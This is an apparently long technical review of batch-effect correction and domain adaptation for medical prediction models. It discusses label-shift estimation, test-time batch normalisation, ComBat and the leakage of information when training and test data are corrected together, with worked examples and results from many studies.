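Here ε is an error rate and *d* is the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. *d*_outcomes is the distance between the outcome frequencies in the two datasets, and *d*_features is the distance between their features after alignment. The bound applies when *d*_outcomes is at least as large as *d*_features. In the example *d*_outcomes is 0.38, so perfect alignment gives a bound of 7 percentage points, much weaker than the 40 points from the simple argument. The bound also holds when the training and new data go through different transformations, as in add-on correction, which changes only the new samples.

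Alignment can also fail when outcome frequencies are equal. In a counterexample from the same paper, training values lie between −1 and 0, and those above −0.5 are positive. New values lie between 1 and 2, and those below 1.5 are positive. Half of each set is positive, and a single rule, "positive between −0.5 and 1.5", classifies both perfectly. Moving both sets to the range from 0 to 1 aligns them exactly, but high values are now positive in one set and negative in the other, so any rule that classifies one set correctly misclassifies the other.

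The researchers also trained neural networks to recognise digits in one image collection and adapt to another by making the features learned from the two collections indistinguishable. Accuracy on the new collection rose within ten iterations and then slowly declined, while training accuracy kept rising. Digit frequencies differed between the collections, so the decline fits the theory, although the experiment did not isolate this cause. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) concludes that learning matched features while minimising training error is fundamentally flawed when outcome frequencies differ.

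### Estimating the new outcome frequencies first

If a clinic knows what share of its patients is sick, it can shift its readings so that their average matches the one the training set would have had with that share. This adds (π′ − π)Δ to each centred reading, which cancels the leftover offset. In the example, the added term is −0.8, and accuracy returns to 84.1%. Raising the threshold to 2.1 to account for the disease being rarer then increases accuracy to 93.0%. An error of 5 percentage points in the assumed share would leave an offset of only 0.1.

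When the share is unknown, the model's own predictions can help to estimate it. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, imagine a pneumonia model trained on data in which 0.1% of patients were ill. In January it suddenly calls 5% ill, and the question is how many really are. With two outcomes, their method solves

share called sick = sensitivity × π′ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π′)

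for π′, using the sensitivity and specificity measured on labelled training data. In the two-class example without a machine offset, the model calls 22.7% of the new patients sick. Since it calls 84.1% of sick people and 15.9% of healthy people sick, the true share must be 10%. The model need not be accurate or well calibrated, but it must do better than chance, and every outcome in the new data must also occur in the training data. With 70 new patients, the estimate has a standard error of about 7 percentage points.

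An older approach, expectation-maximisation (EM), adjusts every patient's predicted probability to an assumed outcome frequency, averages the results to get a new frequency, and repeats. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) cites earlier work in which EM with well-calibrated probabilities clearly outperformed methods like that of Lipton and colleagues. Its own method, LEIP, did better still on two standard image collections.

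All these estimators assume pure label shift, and a batch offset breaks this assumption. If the machine adds 1 to every score, the model classifies 54.8% of the new patients as sick, and the equation gives a share of 57% instead of 10%. Centring first does not solve this, because the estimate is then 46%, close to the training share that centring has imposed. The clinic needs to know either the offset or the share to find the other.

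An offset and a new mix of outcomes can still be separated in principle, because an offset moves the whole distribution without changing its shape, whereas a new mix changes the shape. In the example, the variance of the scores is 2 when half the patients are sick and 1.36 when 10% are, whatever the offset. *Domain Adaptation as a Problem of Inference on Graphical Models* (2020) notes that arbitrary changes in the distribution of the data within each outcome cannot be identified from unlabelled data, but that changes in level and spread can. ComBat's formula describes changes in level and spread.

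The clinic can centre the new data for an assumed share, estimate the share again, and repeat. In the example, the estimates start at 46%, reach 16% after ten rounds and settle at 10%. But for a standard error of 5 percentage points, the clinic would need about 800 new patients, compared with about 150 if it knew that the machine had no offset. The calculation also assumes that the machine does not change the spread.

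Recent methods combine the two tasks in more complicated models. *Unsupervised Adaptation from FDG to PSMA PET/CT for 3D Lesion Detection* (2026) adapts a cancer detector from scans made with one radioactive tracer to scans made with another. The method uses the model's own predictions to estimate how common and how large the lesions are in the new scans, then uses those estimates to choose which predictions to train on.

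Harrar and Shaham (2026), in *Revisiting batch effect correction*, first assume that biology is independent of batch, which rules out a change in mix. When batches contain different proportions of cell types, they group the cells into clusters and align only the clusters that contain cells from more than one batch. A cell type found in a single batch therefore keeps its differences from other cells. This method suits experiments that measure many cells per batch. A clinic with 20 new patients would have too few samples to form reliable clusters, and measuring a reference material in both batches would be a more practical way to find the offset.

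## Batch correction in neural networks and on learned features

The corrections so far change the readings before the model receives them. A neural network also allows correction of the intermediate values it computes from an image. Many networks already standardise these values in a step called batch normalisation. Recalculating the averages used in this step from a new hospital's images can adapt the network to that hospital without labelled images. This is a form of alignment, so it needs enough new samples and can fail when the mix of outcomes changes.

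### Standardisation inside the network

A neural network for images works in layers, and each layer computes a set of channels. A channel holds the strength of one learned feature, such as an edge or a patch of purple stain, at every position in the image. Batch normalisation rescales the values *x* of each channel:

*x̂* = (*x* − μ) / √(σ² + ε)

μ and σ² are the channel's mean and variance, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. During training, the software calculates μ and σ² over a group of images, which machine learning researchers call a batch even if the images come from different laboratories. The software also keeps running averages of μ and σ². After training, the network uses these averages for every new image, so the prediction for one patient does not depend on other patients.

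If a new scanner makes every image darker, the channel values shift, but the network still subtracts the training mean. Later layers then receive values outside their training range. In *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift*, Nado, Padhy and colleagues (2020) recalculated the mean μ and variance σ² from the new images without changing the learned weights. They call this prediction-time batch normalisation.

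It is the same operation as standardising a gene towards the training set. If *x*′ is the standardised value of *x* and the network applies its stored statistics to it, the result is

(*x*′ − μ_train) / σ_train = (*x* − μ_new) / σ_new

Apart from ε, this is the layer's output when it uses the new statistics directly. The network repeats the adjustment at every batch normalisation layer, so it can also correct distortions that are not a simple shift in the pixels.

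A channel has a value at every position, so even one image supplies thousands of values for estimating μ and σ², but they all come from one patient. If most of a slide is tumour, the tumour raises the average of the channels that respond to it, and subtracting that average removes part of the signal.

### Mixing stored and new statistics

A compromise is to use a weighted average of the stored and new statistics. Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, used the formulas

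μ̄ = *N*/(*N* + *n*) × μ_train + *n*/(*N* + *n*) × μ_new

σ̄² = *N*/(*N* + *n*) × σ²_train + *n*/(*N* + *n*) × σ²_new

where *n* is the number of new images and *N* is a number the user chooses. The stored statistics count as much as *N* new images would. With *N* = 0 the network uses only the new statistics, and with a very large *N* it makes no correction. Schneider and colleagues suggest a value between 8 and 128 when there are fewer than 32 new images.

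With *N* = 16 and eight new images, the new statistics get a weight of one third. If a machine adds 1 to every score in the two-class example, the mixture removes about a third of the offset. ComBat's shrinkage formula is similar, but it pulls each feature's offset towards the typical offset of the batch rather than towards zero.

The mixture also limits the harm when the proportion of sick patients changes. If the machine has no offset and only 10% of the new patients are sick, full centring creates an average offset of 0.8, compared with 0.27 for the mixture.

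### The 2020 experiments

Schneider and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet-C, a standard set of 50,000 photographs in 1,000 categories with 15 kinds of artificial distortion, such as blur, at five strengths. Without adaptation, ResNet-50, a widely used network, classified 39.2% of the distorted photographs correctly. Adapting to groups of eight images raised this to 48.6%, and adapting to all the images with the same distortion raised it to 50.7%. When the researchers ignored the stored statistics, adaptation improved accuracy only with about eight or more images, but with *N* = 16 it did so with a single image.

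Nado and colleagues found that groups of 100 images gave most of the benefit. They also calculated the statistics from the first group with each distortion and reused them for later groups, which reduced performance only slightly. A hospital could do this once per scanner to avoid test set bias.

These experiments suited the method well because the underlying photographs stayed the same, so nearly all the difference between old and new images came from the distortion. On ImageNet-v2, a newly collected set of undistorted photographs with the same mix of categories, prediction-time batch normalisation lowered accuracy from 62.0% to 58.3%. Nado and colleagues expected this, because the stored statistics were still accurate for these photographs and replacing them only added estimation error.

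The benefit of adaptation also disappeared in networks trained on very large image collections. Schneider and colleagues measured error relative to that of an older network. For one design trained only on ImageNet, adaptation cut the relative error from 66.6% to 56.7%. After training on 3.5 billion Instagram images, the same design had a relative error of 51.7% without adaptation and 51.6% with it. For a larger version, adaptation raised the relative error from 45.7% to 47.3%.

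### Tests on slides from different hospitals

Later methods also adjust some of the network's weights or its final predictions while it is in use. Researchers call the whole family test-time adaptation. Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *A Large Scale Benchmark for Test Time Adaptation Methods*, sort twenty such methods for medical images into four groups, by whether they transform the image, align the features, constrain the outputs or estimate prior information about the new images.

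Bahumanya, Harshith and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Stability of Test-Time Adaptation in Computational Pathology*, compared 16 test-time adaptation methods against leaving the network unadapted. Most of their data came from Camelyon17, a set of lymph node microscope slides from five hospitals, where the task is to recognise small patches that contain tumour. They also used a nine-class set of colorectal tissue images, and tested five networks, for 2,958 runs in total. The table gives the average change from the unadapted network for some of the methods.

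| Method | What it does | Change in AUC | Change in calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| BN-Adapt | Replaces the stored means and variances | −0.016 | +0.010 |
| Tent | Adjusts the normalisation layers to make predictions more confident | +0.001 | 0.000 |
| CoTTA | Updates the network to agree with a running average of itself | +0.001 | 0.000 |
| ROID | Favours confident and varied predictions, and corrects for class frequencies | −0.039 | +0.020 |
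| LAME | Makes predictions for similar images more alike | 0.000 | +0.027 |
| T3A | Rebuilds the class profiles from confident predictions | −0.134 | +0.199 |

No method raised the average AUC by more than 0.001. The average loss with BN-Adapt, which is prediction-time batch normalisation, understates the loss in some of the five networks. Three were transformers, which normally do not use batch normalisation, and BN-Adapt did not change which parts of the image influenced their predictions. If their AUC was also unchanged, the other two networks lost an average of 0.03 to 0.04 in AUC.

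Many of the failures would not have shown up in the AUC alone. In 54 runs, the AUC changed by less than 0.02 while the calibration error rose by more than 0.05, and 51 of these runs used LAME or T3A.

### Changed outcome mixes in image benchmarks

Camelyon17 is well suited to studying changes in the outcome mix, because the share of tumour patches varies widely between slides. *PRISM* (2026) reports that splitting the collection by slide gave shares from 0.1% to 83%. Within one hospital, the share was 5.8% in the training part and 81% in the test part. The study therefore fixed the share at 50% everywhere, so that differences in calibration would reflect the hospitals and not the mix. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) also uses a version of Camelyon17 with balanced classes. Balancing is reasonable for those studies, but it removes the changes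 in outcome mix under which alignment is most likely to fail.

*Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* (2026) tests that condition on images of blood cells, using features from 15 pretrained networks and 18 combinations of source and cell-type mix for the new images. Standardising the new features as a group made predictions worse when the mix was realistic, with neutrophils (the most common white blood cells) in the majority. Centring the data from a clinic fails in the same way when few of its patients are sick.

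Their remedy sorts the new cells by the type the model predicts, then gives each predicted type equal weight in the new statistics. It outperformed the unadapted model in all 18 combinations, by 0.059 on average (range 0.007 to 0.109).

The remedy relies on the first predictions being roughly right, as the two-class example shows. Suppose 10% of the new patients are sick and the machine has no offset. Ordinary centring creates an offset of 0.80. Class-balanced centring, which averages the patients predicted to be sick and those predicted to be healthy separately and weights the two averages equally, creates an offset of only 0.23. But if the machine adds 1 to every score, the model classifies half of the healthy patients as sick, and both averages are wrong. Class-balanced centring then leaves an offset of 0.89, compared with 0.80 for ordinary centring.

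### Correcting the features of pretrained models

Many medical applications now start from a foundation model, a large network pretrained on a broad collection of data, usually without labels. The network turns each image into a list of numbers called an embedding, and researchers train a small classifier on the embeddings. They can correct batch effects in either the images or the embeddings.

Correcting the images can improve accuracy considerably. *When Do Histology Foundation Models Need Geometric Test-Time Augmentation?* (2026) compares pathology models on two versions of a set of tissue images. Average balanced accuracy was 94.0% on the version with standardised staining colours and 86.9% on the version without. Averaging the predictions over rotated and mirrored copies of each image, the paper's main subject, added only 0.3 points.

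The evidence is more mixed for embeddings. In *Batch Effects In Brain Foundation Model Embeddings*, Tao, Baker and colleagues (2026) studied two models of brain activity, BrainLM and SwiFT. They computed embeddings from functional MRI scans in three multi-site collections, which covered schizophrenia, autism and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). They then trained classifiers on the embeddings, before and after ComBat, to predict either the scanning site or the person's diagnosis. The table shows accuracy on the ADHD collection, which has nine sites.

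| Embedding and classifier | Site, before ComBat | Site, after | Diagnosis, before | Diagnosis, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrainLM, linear | 94.3% | 28.5% | 66.7% | 65.8% |
| BrainLM, nonlinear | 89.9% | 64.0% | 67.5% | 68.4% |
| SwiFT, linear | 89.5% | 25.4% | 71.1% | 61.0% |
| SwiFT, nonlinear | 85.1% | 52.2% | 68.4% | 65.8% |

After ComBat, the linear classifier could no longer identify the site; it was about as accurate as always guessing the largest site, which supplied 28% of the people. The nonlinear classifier still identified the site more than half the time. ComBat equalises each feature's mean and variance across sites, but the nonlinear classifier can use other differences, such as how the features vary together.

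Tao and colleagues describe diagnosis prediction as essentially unaffected. This is true on average, as accuracy rose by 0.8 percentage points across the three collections, two models and three kinds of classifier. Individual changes ranged from a 10-point loss for SwiFT on ADHD to a 14-point gain for BrainLM on schizophrenia. The schizophrenia test set had only about 100 people, so a change of several points there could easily be due to chance.

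The ADHD result also depends on how patients were spread across the sites. Two of the nine sites had scanned only healthy controls, and controls made up 64% of the collection. Predicting the more common diagnosis at each person's site would be right for 67% of people, about as often as the classifiers using BrainLM. Some of SwiFT's accuracy may therefore have come from recognising sites, and ComBat would have removed that part. In that case, the drop from 71.1% to 61.0% would not reflect a loss of information about ADHD.

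Tao and colleagues showed how strong this shortcut can be by taking all the controls from one site and all the patients from another. The classifier on SwiFT's ADHD embeddings then reached 100% accuracy, and did so again when they swapped the sites. When they included controls and patients from both sites, its accuracy was 60.8%.

### Predicting how drugs act

Correction clearly helped in a study of cell images. In *Cell-DINO*, Moutakanni, Couprie and colleagues (2025) trained a network without labels on microscope images of fluorescently stained cells. They used its embeddings to predict a drug's mechanism of action, meaning how it affects the cell, from images of lung cancer cells treated with approved drugs from a collection of 1,571.

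For correction they used sphering, a transformation usually computed from untreated control wells, which differ from each other mostly for technical reasons. Sphering shrinks the directions in which these wells vary most and stretches the others, until the wells vary equally in all directions.

| Embedding | Score with correction | Score without correction | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell-DINO | 7.67 | 5.48 | 28% |
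| SubCell | 7.65 | 6.18 | 19% |
| CP-CNN | 7.32 | 5.54 | 24% |
| OpenPhenom | 6.40 | 4.09 | 36% |

The score is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when the model ranks the right mechanisms above the wrong ones. Without correction, the four networks lost 19% to 36% of this score, far more than the variation between repeated runs.

The control wells probably explain much of the difference from the brain study. They work like a reference material measured in every batch, so the estimate of the batch effect does not depend on which drugs were on which plate. The brain study had no equivalent, because no one scanned the same people at every site. The Cell-DINO classifier was also trained on corrected embeddings, so part of the gain may come from a better model. The paper cautions that in other datasets a batch effect can inflate the measured performance rather than lower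 it.

### Choosing which batch variable to correct

Medical images usually have several possible batch variables. A CT scan has a manufacturer, a scanner model, a tube voltage and a reconstruction kernel, and someone has to choose which of them defines the batches before running ComBat. Lozano-Montoya, Urbanos and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Batch-Variable Selection for ComBat-Based Radiomic Harmonization*, developed ParsiComBat, which makes this choice. They applied it to radiomic features, which are measurements of a tumour's intensity and texture that software calculates from the image.

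ParsiComBat ranks the recorded variables by how strongly the features differ between their groups, and drops variables that largely duplicate a higher-ranked one. It then tries ComBat on every ordered sequence of up to three of the remaining variables. Each sequence gets a score, with 90% of the weight on how much of the batch effect it removes and 10% on how well it preserves the correlations between features. If no score reaches a fixed threshold, the method leaves the data uncorrected. In simulations, it picked the right variable in 92.9% of trials with a known batch effect and made no correction in 99.2% of trials without one.

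kBET measures the remaining batch effect by checking whether each sample's nearest neighbours come from the different batches in the expected proportions, and its score is the share of checks that fail. In 422 lung cancer CT scans, correcting for the reconstruction kernel, which ParsiComBat selected, lowered the score from 0.276 to 0.032. Correcting for the manufacturer, the conventional choice, lowered it only to 0.176. In 980 breast MRI scans, ParsiComBat selected slice thickness and manufacturer, and correcting for both lowered the score from 0.680 to 0.325.

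They then trained models on the uncorrected and corrected features. For the breast scans, the models predicted whether the tumour disappeared completely after drug treatment. The last three rows show external tests of the models trained on the 980 breast scans.

| Outcome and test data | AUC, no correction | AUC, ParsiComBat | AUC, ComBat for every usable variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung cancer stage, cross-validation | 0.734 | 0.721 | 0.722 |
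| Lung cancer survival, cross-validation | 0.594 | 0.584 | 0.576 |
| Breast cancer response, cross-validation | 0.697 | 0.680 | 0.675 |
| Breast cancer response, Duke (280 patients) | 0.649 | 0.652 | 0.627 |
| Breast cancer response, ISPY1 (167 patients) | 0.677 | 0.687 | 0.704 |
| Breast cancer response, NACT (64 patients) | 0.585 | 0.605 | 0.583 |

ParsiComBat did slightly worse than no correction in cross-validation and slightly better in the external tests, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The smallest external test had 11 patients whose tumours disappeared, so it could not have detected a modest gain or loss.

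Lozano-Montoya and colleagues suggest three explanations. The final models used only 3 to 11 features, so most of the corrected features had no influence on the predictions. The technical variation may have been unrelated to the outcome. And the researchers had estimated the offsets from the training scans, so the correction could not remove differences specific to the external hospitals.

### Why hiding the batch is a poor measure of success

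Researchers often judge a correction by whether a classifier can still identify the batch. But the classifier can use every feature, including those the outcome doesn't depend on.

Suppose an outcome model uses only gene A, as in the two-class example, and a new machine adds 0.5 to each of 100 other genes that vary independently with a standard deviation of 1. A classifier that sums the 100 genes identifies the machine with 99.4% accuracy, but the outcome model's accuracy stays at 84.1%. Now suppose the machine instead adds 1 to gene A and changes nothing else. The best possible classifier identifies the machine with only 62% accuracy, but the outcome model's accuracy falls to 73.9%. Perfect correction would make the batch undetectable in both cases, but the accuracy of identifying the machine would fall much more in the first case, where correction doesn't improve the outcome model's predictions.

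A correction can also hide the batch by destroying information. Replacing every reading with the training average would make the batches identical and prediction impossible. *Histopathology Image Normalization via Latent Manifold Compaction* (2026) gives a milder example, with lymph node slides from two centres. Simple stain colour standardisation brought the two sets somewhat closer together and kept tumour and normal tissue apart. A more powerful method, StainFuser, brought the sets closer still but made tumour and normal tissue harder to distinguish. The paper's own method best combined the two goals. When the outcome mix differs between hospitals, even perfectly measured data can reveal the hospital, and hiding it completely erases part of the disease signal.

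Tests of the remaining batch effect can also disagree, as the linear and nonlinear classifiers did for the brain embeddings. Reinhardt, Liu and Kundu (2026), in *Spatially-Informed Image Harmonization Results in Improved Scanner Effect Removal and Prediction*, compared ComBat with their own method, Tensor-ComBat, on 2,108 brain scans from 58 sites. Before correction, the average thickness of the cortex differed significantly between scanners at 92% of the points measured. Both methods reduced this to less than 0.5%, so this test showed little difference between them. But ComBat left significantly more outliers, which could harm later predictions.

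Checking that the biological signal survives correction is better than checking only that the batch effect is gone, but it does not guarantee good predictions elsewhere. In *Same Encoder, Different Winner*, Treis, Moshkov and colleagues (2026) applied Harmony, a method that groups similar samples and aligns the batches within each group, to embeddings of cell images. Across three datasets, Harmony on average raised the score for mixing the batches by 0.185 to 0.244 and changed the score for preserving biology by less than 0.01.

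In one of these datasets, each well of cells had one gene switched off. After Harmony, embeddings of whole image crops and embeddings of cells cut out of their background were almost equally good at matching wells with the same inactive gene within the study (0.760 and 0.716). For wells from a batch held out of training, however, the right gene was among the top ten search results 31.3% of the time with whole crops and 10.0% with cut-out cells.

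Comparing the corrected model's outcome predictions with the uncorrected model's avoids these problems but requires some new samples with known outcomes. *MedAdaptAgent* (2026) describes a system for adapting medical imaging models to new hospitals, and found that comparing each adapted model with the original reduced the number of harmful updates. The largest gains in segmentation (outlining organs or lesions) came from training on labelled images.

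## Studies that compare corrected with uncorrected new samples

Researchers have compared predictions on corrected and uncorrected samples in gene expression, microbiome and brain-imaging data. Correction improved predictions in some comparisons, made no difference in others and made predictions much worse in a few. Some of the comparisons were not fair tests, so their results are weaker evidence.

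### What makes a comparison fair

A fair comparison tests a correction under the conditions in which a hospital would use it, so the new samples must come from a batch that was not used in training. A random split of one dataset puts the same batches in both parts, yet many studies use only this kind of split. In *Learning from drops*, Andueza, Villoslada-Blanco and colleagues (2026) reviewed 25 cancer studies that combined several kinds of markers from blood or other body fluids in one model. Only six tested the model on a completely independent dataset.

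Both arms must also use the same model. Add-on ComBat with a single training batch allows this, but mean-centring in its usual form does not, because researchers fit a second model to the centred training data. Any gain in accuracy may then come from adjusting the new samples or from a better model. Testing all four combinations of corrected and uncorrected training and new samples would separate these effects, but none of the studies below does this.

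Finally, the correction must not use the outcomes of the new samples, because nobody knows them when the model is in use.

### How joint correction leaks information

Yamaguchi, Kawanishi and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter development and validation of a serum microRNA–based diagnostic model*, measured microRNAs in the blood serum of 345 women with breast cancer and 373 women without cancer. They trained a model on 569 samples and tested it on the other 149, where its AUC was 0.875. But they had run ComBat on all 718 samples together, with the sequencing run as the batch and the diagnosis as a known condition to preserve. They state that the correction parameters therefore came from both training and test samples.

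When ComBat is given the diagnoses, it estimates the effect of cancer on each microRNA and adjusts each run's average to match its share of cancer patients. A run with many patients ends up with higher readings of every microRNA that ComBat estimates to be raised in cancer. The corrected readings of the test samples then contain information about their diagnoses.

Suppose a study measures 100 microRNAs that have nothing to do with cancer, each with a standard deviation of 1. The training set is one run with 20 patients and 20 controls, and the test set is two more runs, one with 40 patients and one with 40 controls. On each microRNA, the averages of the training patients and controls will differ by chance, typically by about 0.32. ComBat treats this difference as a disease effect. Each test run contains only one group, so the test runs provide no separate estimate of the disease effect, and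 ComBat shifts them until their averages differ by the same chance amounts. A linear score that weights each microRNA by its difference in the training run will then classify about 94% of the test samples correctly, with an AUC of 0.99. Without the correction, it would classify half of them correctly. ComBat's shrinkage would weaken the effect somewhat but not remove it.

If every run contains the same share of patients, ComBat moves all the runs to the same average and this leak largely disappears. The size of the leak in the breast cancer study depends on how evenly the runs mixed patients and controls. The main results include no uncorrected arm, so readers cannot tell from them how large the leak was.

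The test also differed from clinical use in other ways. The test samples came from the same collection as the training samples, so the test did not involve an unseen hospital or laboratory. The patients came from different hospitals than the controls, and ComBat corrected for the run but not for the hospital. The AUC on the test set was higher than the 0.823 in cross-validation, probably partly because the test set contained more advanced cancers. It included all 14 women with stage IV disease, and the model detected 13 of them.

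Joint correction without the outcomes is less serious, but it still lets the new samples alter the training data and therefore the model.

### Microarray batches and studies

Luo and colleagues made the earliest large comparison. They used data from a microarray quality-control project, which covered three makes of microarray and several causes of batch effects. They added one cross-tissue and one cross-platform dataset. They predicted outcomes in 120 cases with support vector machines and nearest neighbours, and scored each case with the Matthews correlation.

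| Method | Better than or equivalent to no correction | Worse than no correction |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio-G | 89% | 11% |
| Ratio-A | 85% | 15% |
| EJLR (the add-on form of ComBat) | 83% | 17% |
| Mean-centring | 79% | 21% |
| Standardisation | 75% | 25% |

They concluded that correction is generally advisable and that ratio methods are preferable. However, the first column counts ties as successes, so a method that changed nothing would score 100%. A method with no average benefit would score 75%, as standardisation did, if half the cases were ties and the rest were split evenly between better and worse. It would need ties in 78% of cases to reach Ratio-G's 89%. The percentages are therefore good evidence that correction seldom did harm, but weaker evidence that it often helped.

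Hornung and colleagues made this comparison across studies instead of across batches. They trained a model to predict a person's sex on each of 34 datasets in turn and tested it on the other 33. They added up the correct and incorrect predictions over the 33 test sets to calculate one Matthews correlation per training set.

They repeated this in 756 settings, covering every combination of nine treatments (no correction and eight corrections), two ways of normalising the new arrays, two training set sizes, three test set sizes and seven classifiers. Mean-centring, standardisation and the ratio methods also altered the training data, so with these methods the corrected and uncorrected arms used different fitted models.

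Whether correction helped depended mostly on the classifier:

| Classifier | Effect of the better corrections, with groups of 20 or more |
|---|---|
| Partial least squares | Improved |
| Partial least squares on 2,000 selected genes | Improved |
| PAM | Improved |
| Nearest neighbours on 2,000 selected genes | Improved |
| Boosting | No gain, often slightly worse |
| Boosting on 2,000 selected genes | No gain, often slightly worse |
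| Random forest | No gain overall, much worse for five training sets |

Where correction helped, ComBat, mean-centring, ratio-A and ratio-G were always among the best methods. Neither version of fSVA improved predictions in any setting, and neither did FAbatch, which combines an adjustment of level and spread with the removal of hidden influences. All three often made predictions worse.

Boosting builds a score step by step, changing the weight of only one gene at a time. The researchers stopped it early, so the score used only a few genes with strong effects. Without correction, its predictions across studies were nearly perfect for all but two or three datasets, which did badly both as training and as test sets. When predictions are already nearly perfect, a correction that changes some of them will almost certainly make them worse.

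Hornung and colleagues suggest that a classifier can overfit the distribution of its training data as well as the individual samples. Early stopping may prevent this by keeping only the coarse patterns shared by all studies of the same outcome. Sex is an unusually favourable outcome for this method because a few genes carry most of the information. Boosting might have a smaller advantage for an outcome that depends weakly on each of hundreds of genes.

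### The same correction on two test sets

Van, Alvarez and colleagues (2024), in *A comparison of RNA-Seq data preprocessing pipelines for transcriptomic predictions*, trained a support vector machine to identify which of 14 tissues a sample came from. The 6,295 training samples came from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a large American collection of mostly tumour tissue. They tested the model on two external sets, one of 3,340 healthy samples from the GTEx project and one of 876 samples, mostly tumours, that they assembled from separate studies in two public archives, ICGC and GEO.

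They tried 16 forms of preprocessing, half of them with the batch correction limma, which estimates each batch's average difference for every gene and subtracts it, without ComBat's shrinkage. They measured accuracy by the F1 score, averaged over tissues and weighted by each tissue's number of samples. A tissue's F1 score is high only if the model finds most of its samples and seldom assigns other samples to it.

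| Preprocessing | F1 on GTEx | F1 on ICGC/GEO |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| limma only | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| Best of the eight with limma | 0.77 | 0.59 |
| Best of the seven others without limma | 0.71 | 0.79 |

All eight pipelines with limma beat the baseline on GTEx but did much worse than the baseline on ICGC/GEO. The researchers found the same pattern with TULIP, a neural network another group had trained on TCGA, so the pattern was not specific to their own classifier.

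The table gives the single-tissue results on GTEx without preprocessing and with the best pipeline, which combined quantile normalisation, limma and rescaling.

| Tissue | GTEx samples | F1, uncorrected | F1, corrected | AUC, uncorrected | AUC, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oesophagus and stomach | 706 | 0.04 | 0.59 | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| Breast | 304 | 0.86 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Pancreas | 263 | 0.78 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
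| Salivary gland | 101 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.94 | 0.91 |

Nearly all of the overall gain came from the oesophagus and stomach group, which raised the weighted F1 by about 0.12, while the pancreas lowered it by about 0.06. The uncorrected model classified only 1% of the oesophagus and stomach samples correctly, and the corrected model classified 71% correctly. But the corrected model also assigned about 500 samples from other tissues to this group. Most of the 263 pancreas samples must have been among them, because the model classified almost none of these correctly and made too few other errors to account for the 500.

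The likely cause is batch-outcome confounding. One Canadian centre processed all the oesophagus and stomach samples in the TCGA data, and a second centre processed all the other samples. The centres used different laboratory kits and read lengths. The uncorrected model could therefore learn to identify oesophagus and stomach samples by the Canadian centre's technical profile, which a GTEx stomach sample would lack. Correcting for the centre removes this cue, but it also removes the average difference between these organs and all the others, because the two cannot be separated in these data.

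Correction lowered the AUC for the oesophagus and stomach from 0.94 to 0.77 but raised F1 from 0.04 to 0.59. The uncorrected model ranked these samples well but almost never gave them the right label. Adjusting its cut-off for this tissue might have achieved more than the correction did, but would have required some labelled samples.

On ICGC/GEO, the change in the mix of tissues can explain much of the loss. Liver and pancreas made up 7% of the training samples and 79% of this test set. The description of the correction mentions no tissue labels, so limma would have treated the difference in averages as a batch effect. Liver samples alone made up 5% of the training set and 40% of ICGC/GEO. For a gene active only in the liver, aligning the averages therefore lowers its value in every new sample by about 35% of its liver-specific activity, which makes the liver samples look less like liver.

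Van and colleagues restricted the training set to the six tissues present in ICGC/GEO, but this did not help. The tissue proportions still differed between the two datasets. ICGC/GEO also combined separate studies, and a single offset cannot correct the different batch effects of several laboratories.

The design favoured correction in one respect, because limma adjusted the training and test data together. The researchers acknowledge that this could have leaked information. They also ran reference-batch ComBat, which gave slightly smaller gains on GTEx, and concluded that any overestimate of the benefit was minor. But the two methods differ in more than leakage, so comparing them cannot isolate its effect.

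### Microbiome studies

*Benchmarking and optimizing microbiome-based bioinformatics workflow for non-invasive detection of intestinal tumors* pooled 4,217 stool samples from 22 earlier cohorts. About half had shotgun sequencing, which reads all the DNA in a sample, and the rest had 16S sequencing, which reads one marker gene. The tasks were to detect colorectal cancer and adenomas, the growths it usually develops from. The researchers compared no correction with limma, ComBat and MMUPHin, a ComBat-like method for microbiome data.

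The only clear gain was the rise in cross-validated AUC mentioned earlier, for adenomas with shotgun data, where the training and test samples came from the same pooled cohorts. When the researchers trained on all cohorts but one and tested on the one left out, no correction gave a significant advantage. They then tested 6,048 pipelines without correction. The best pipeline for colorectal cancer had an average AUC of 0.86 on left-out cohorts and 0.86 on a further independent dataset. For adenomas, the corresponding figures were 0.64 and 0.60.

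Chakravarthy (2026), in *Cross-cohort generalization limitations in gut microbiome-based Alzheimer's disease classifiers*, asked whether correction could restore the accuracy that classifiers lose between cohorts. The study used 401 stool samples from four cohorts, three Chinese and one from Kazakhstan. Logistic regression distinguished Alzheimer's patients from healthy people with an average AUC of 0.822 when trained and tested within one cohort, and 0.652 when trained on three cohorts and tested on the fourth. LightGBM's average, using boosted decision trees, fell from 0.774 to 0.641.

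The study then corrected the data with ComBat-seq, a version of ComBat for count data, and with MMUPHin, once without the diagnoses and once with them. This experiment used a fixed list of 396 bacterial genera, so its baseline differs slightly from the figures above.

| Correction | AUC on left-out cohort, logistic regression | AUC on left-out cohort, LightGBM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.640 | 0.647 |
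| ComBat-seq without diagnoses | 0.634 | 0.654 |
| MMUPHin without diagnoses | 0.639 | 0.648 |
| ComBat-seq with diagnoses | 0.493 | 0.555 |
| MMUPHin with diagnoses | 0.612 | 0.582 |

Without the diagnoses, no average changed by more than 0.007. This is negligible compared with the 95% intervals for single cohorts, which were around 0.2 wide. Both methods still estimated their parameters from all four cohorts together, including the one left out for testing, so even this version was not a pure add-on correction.

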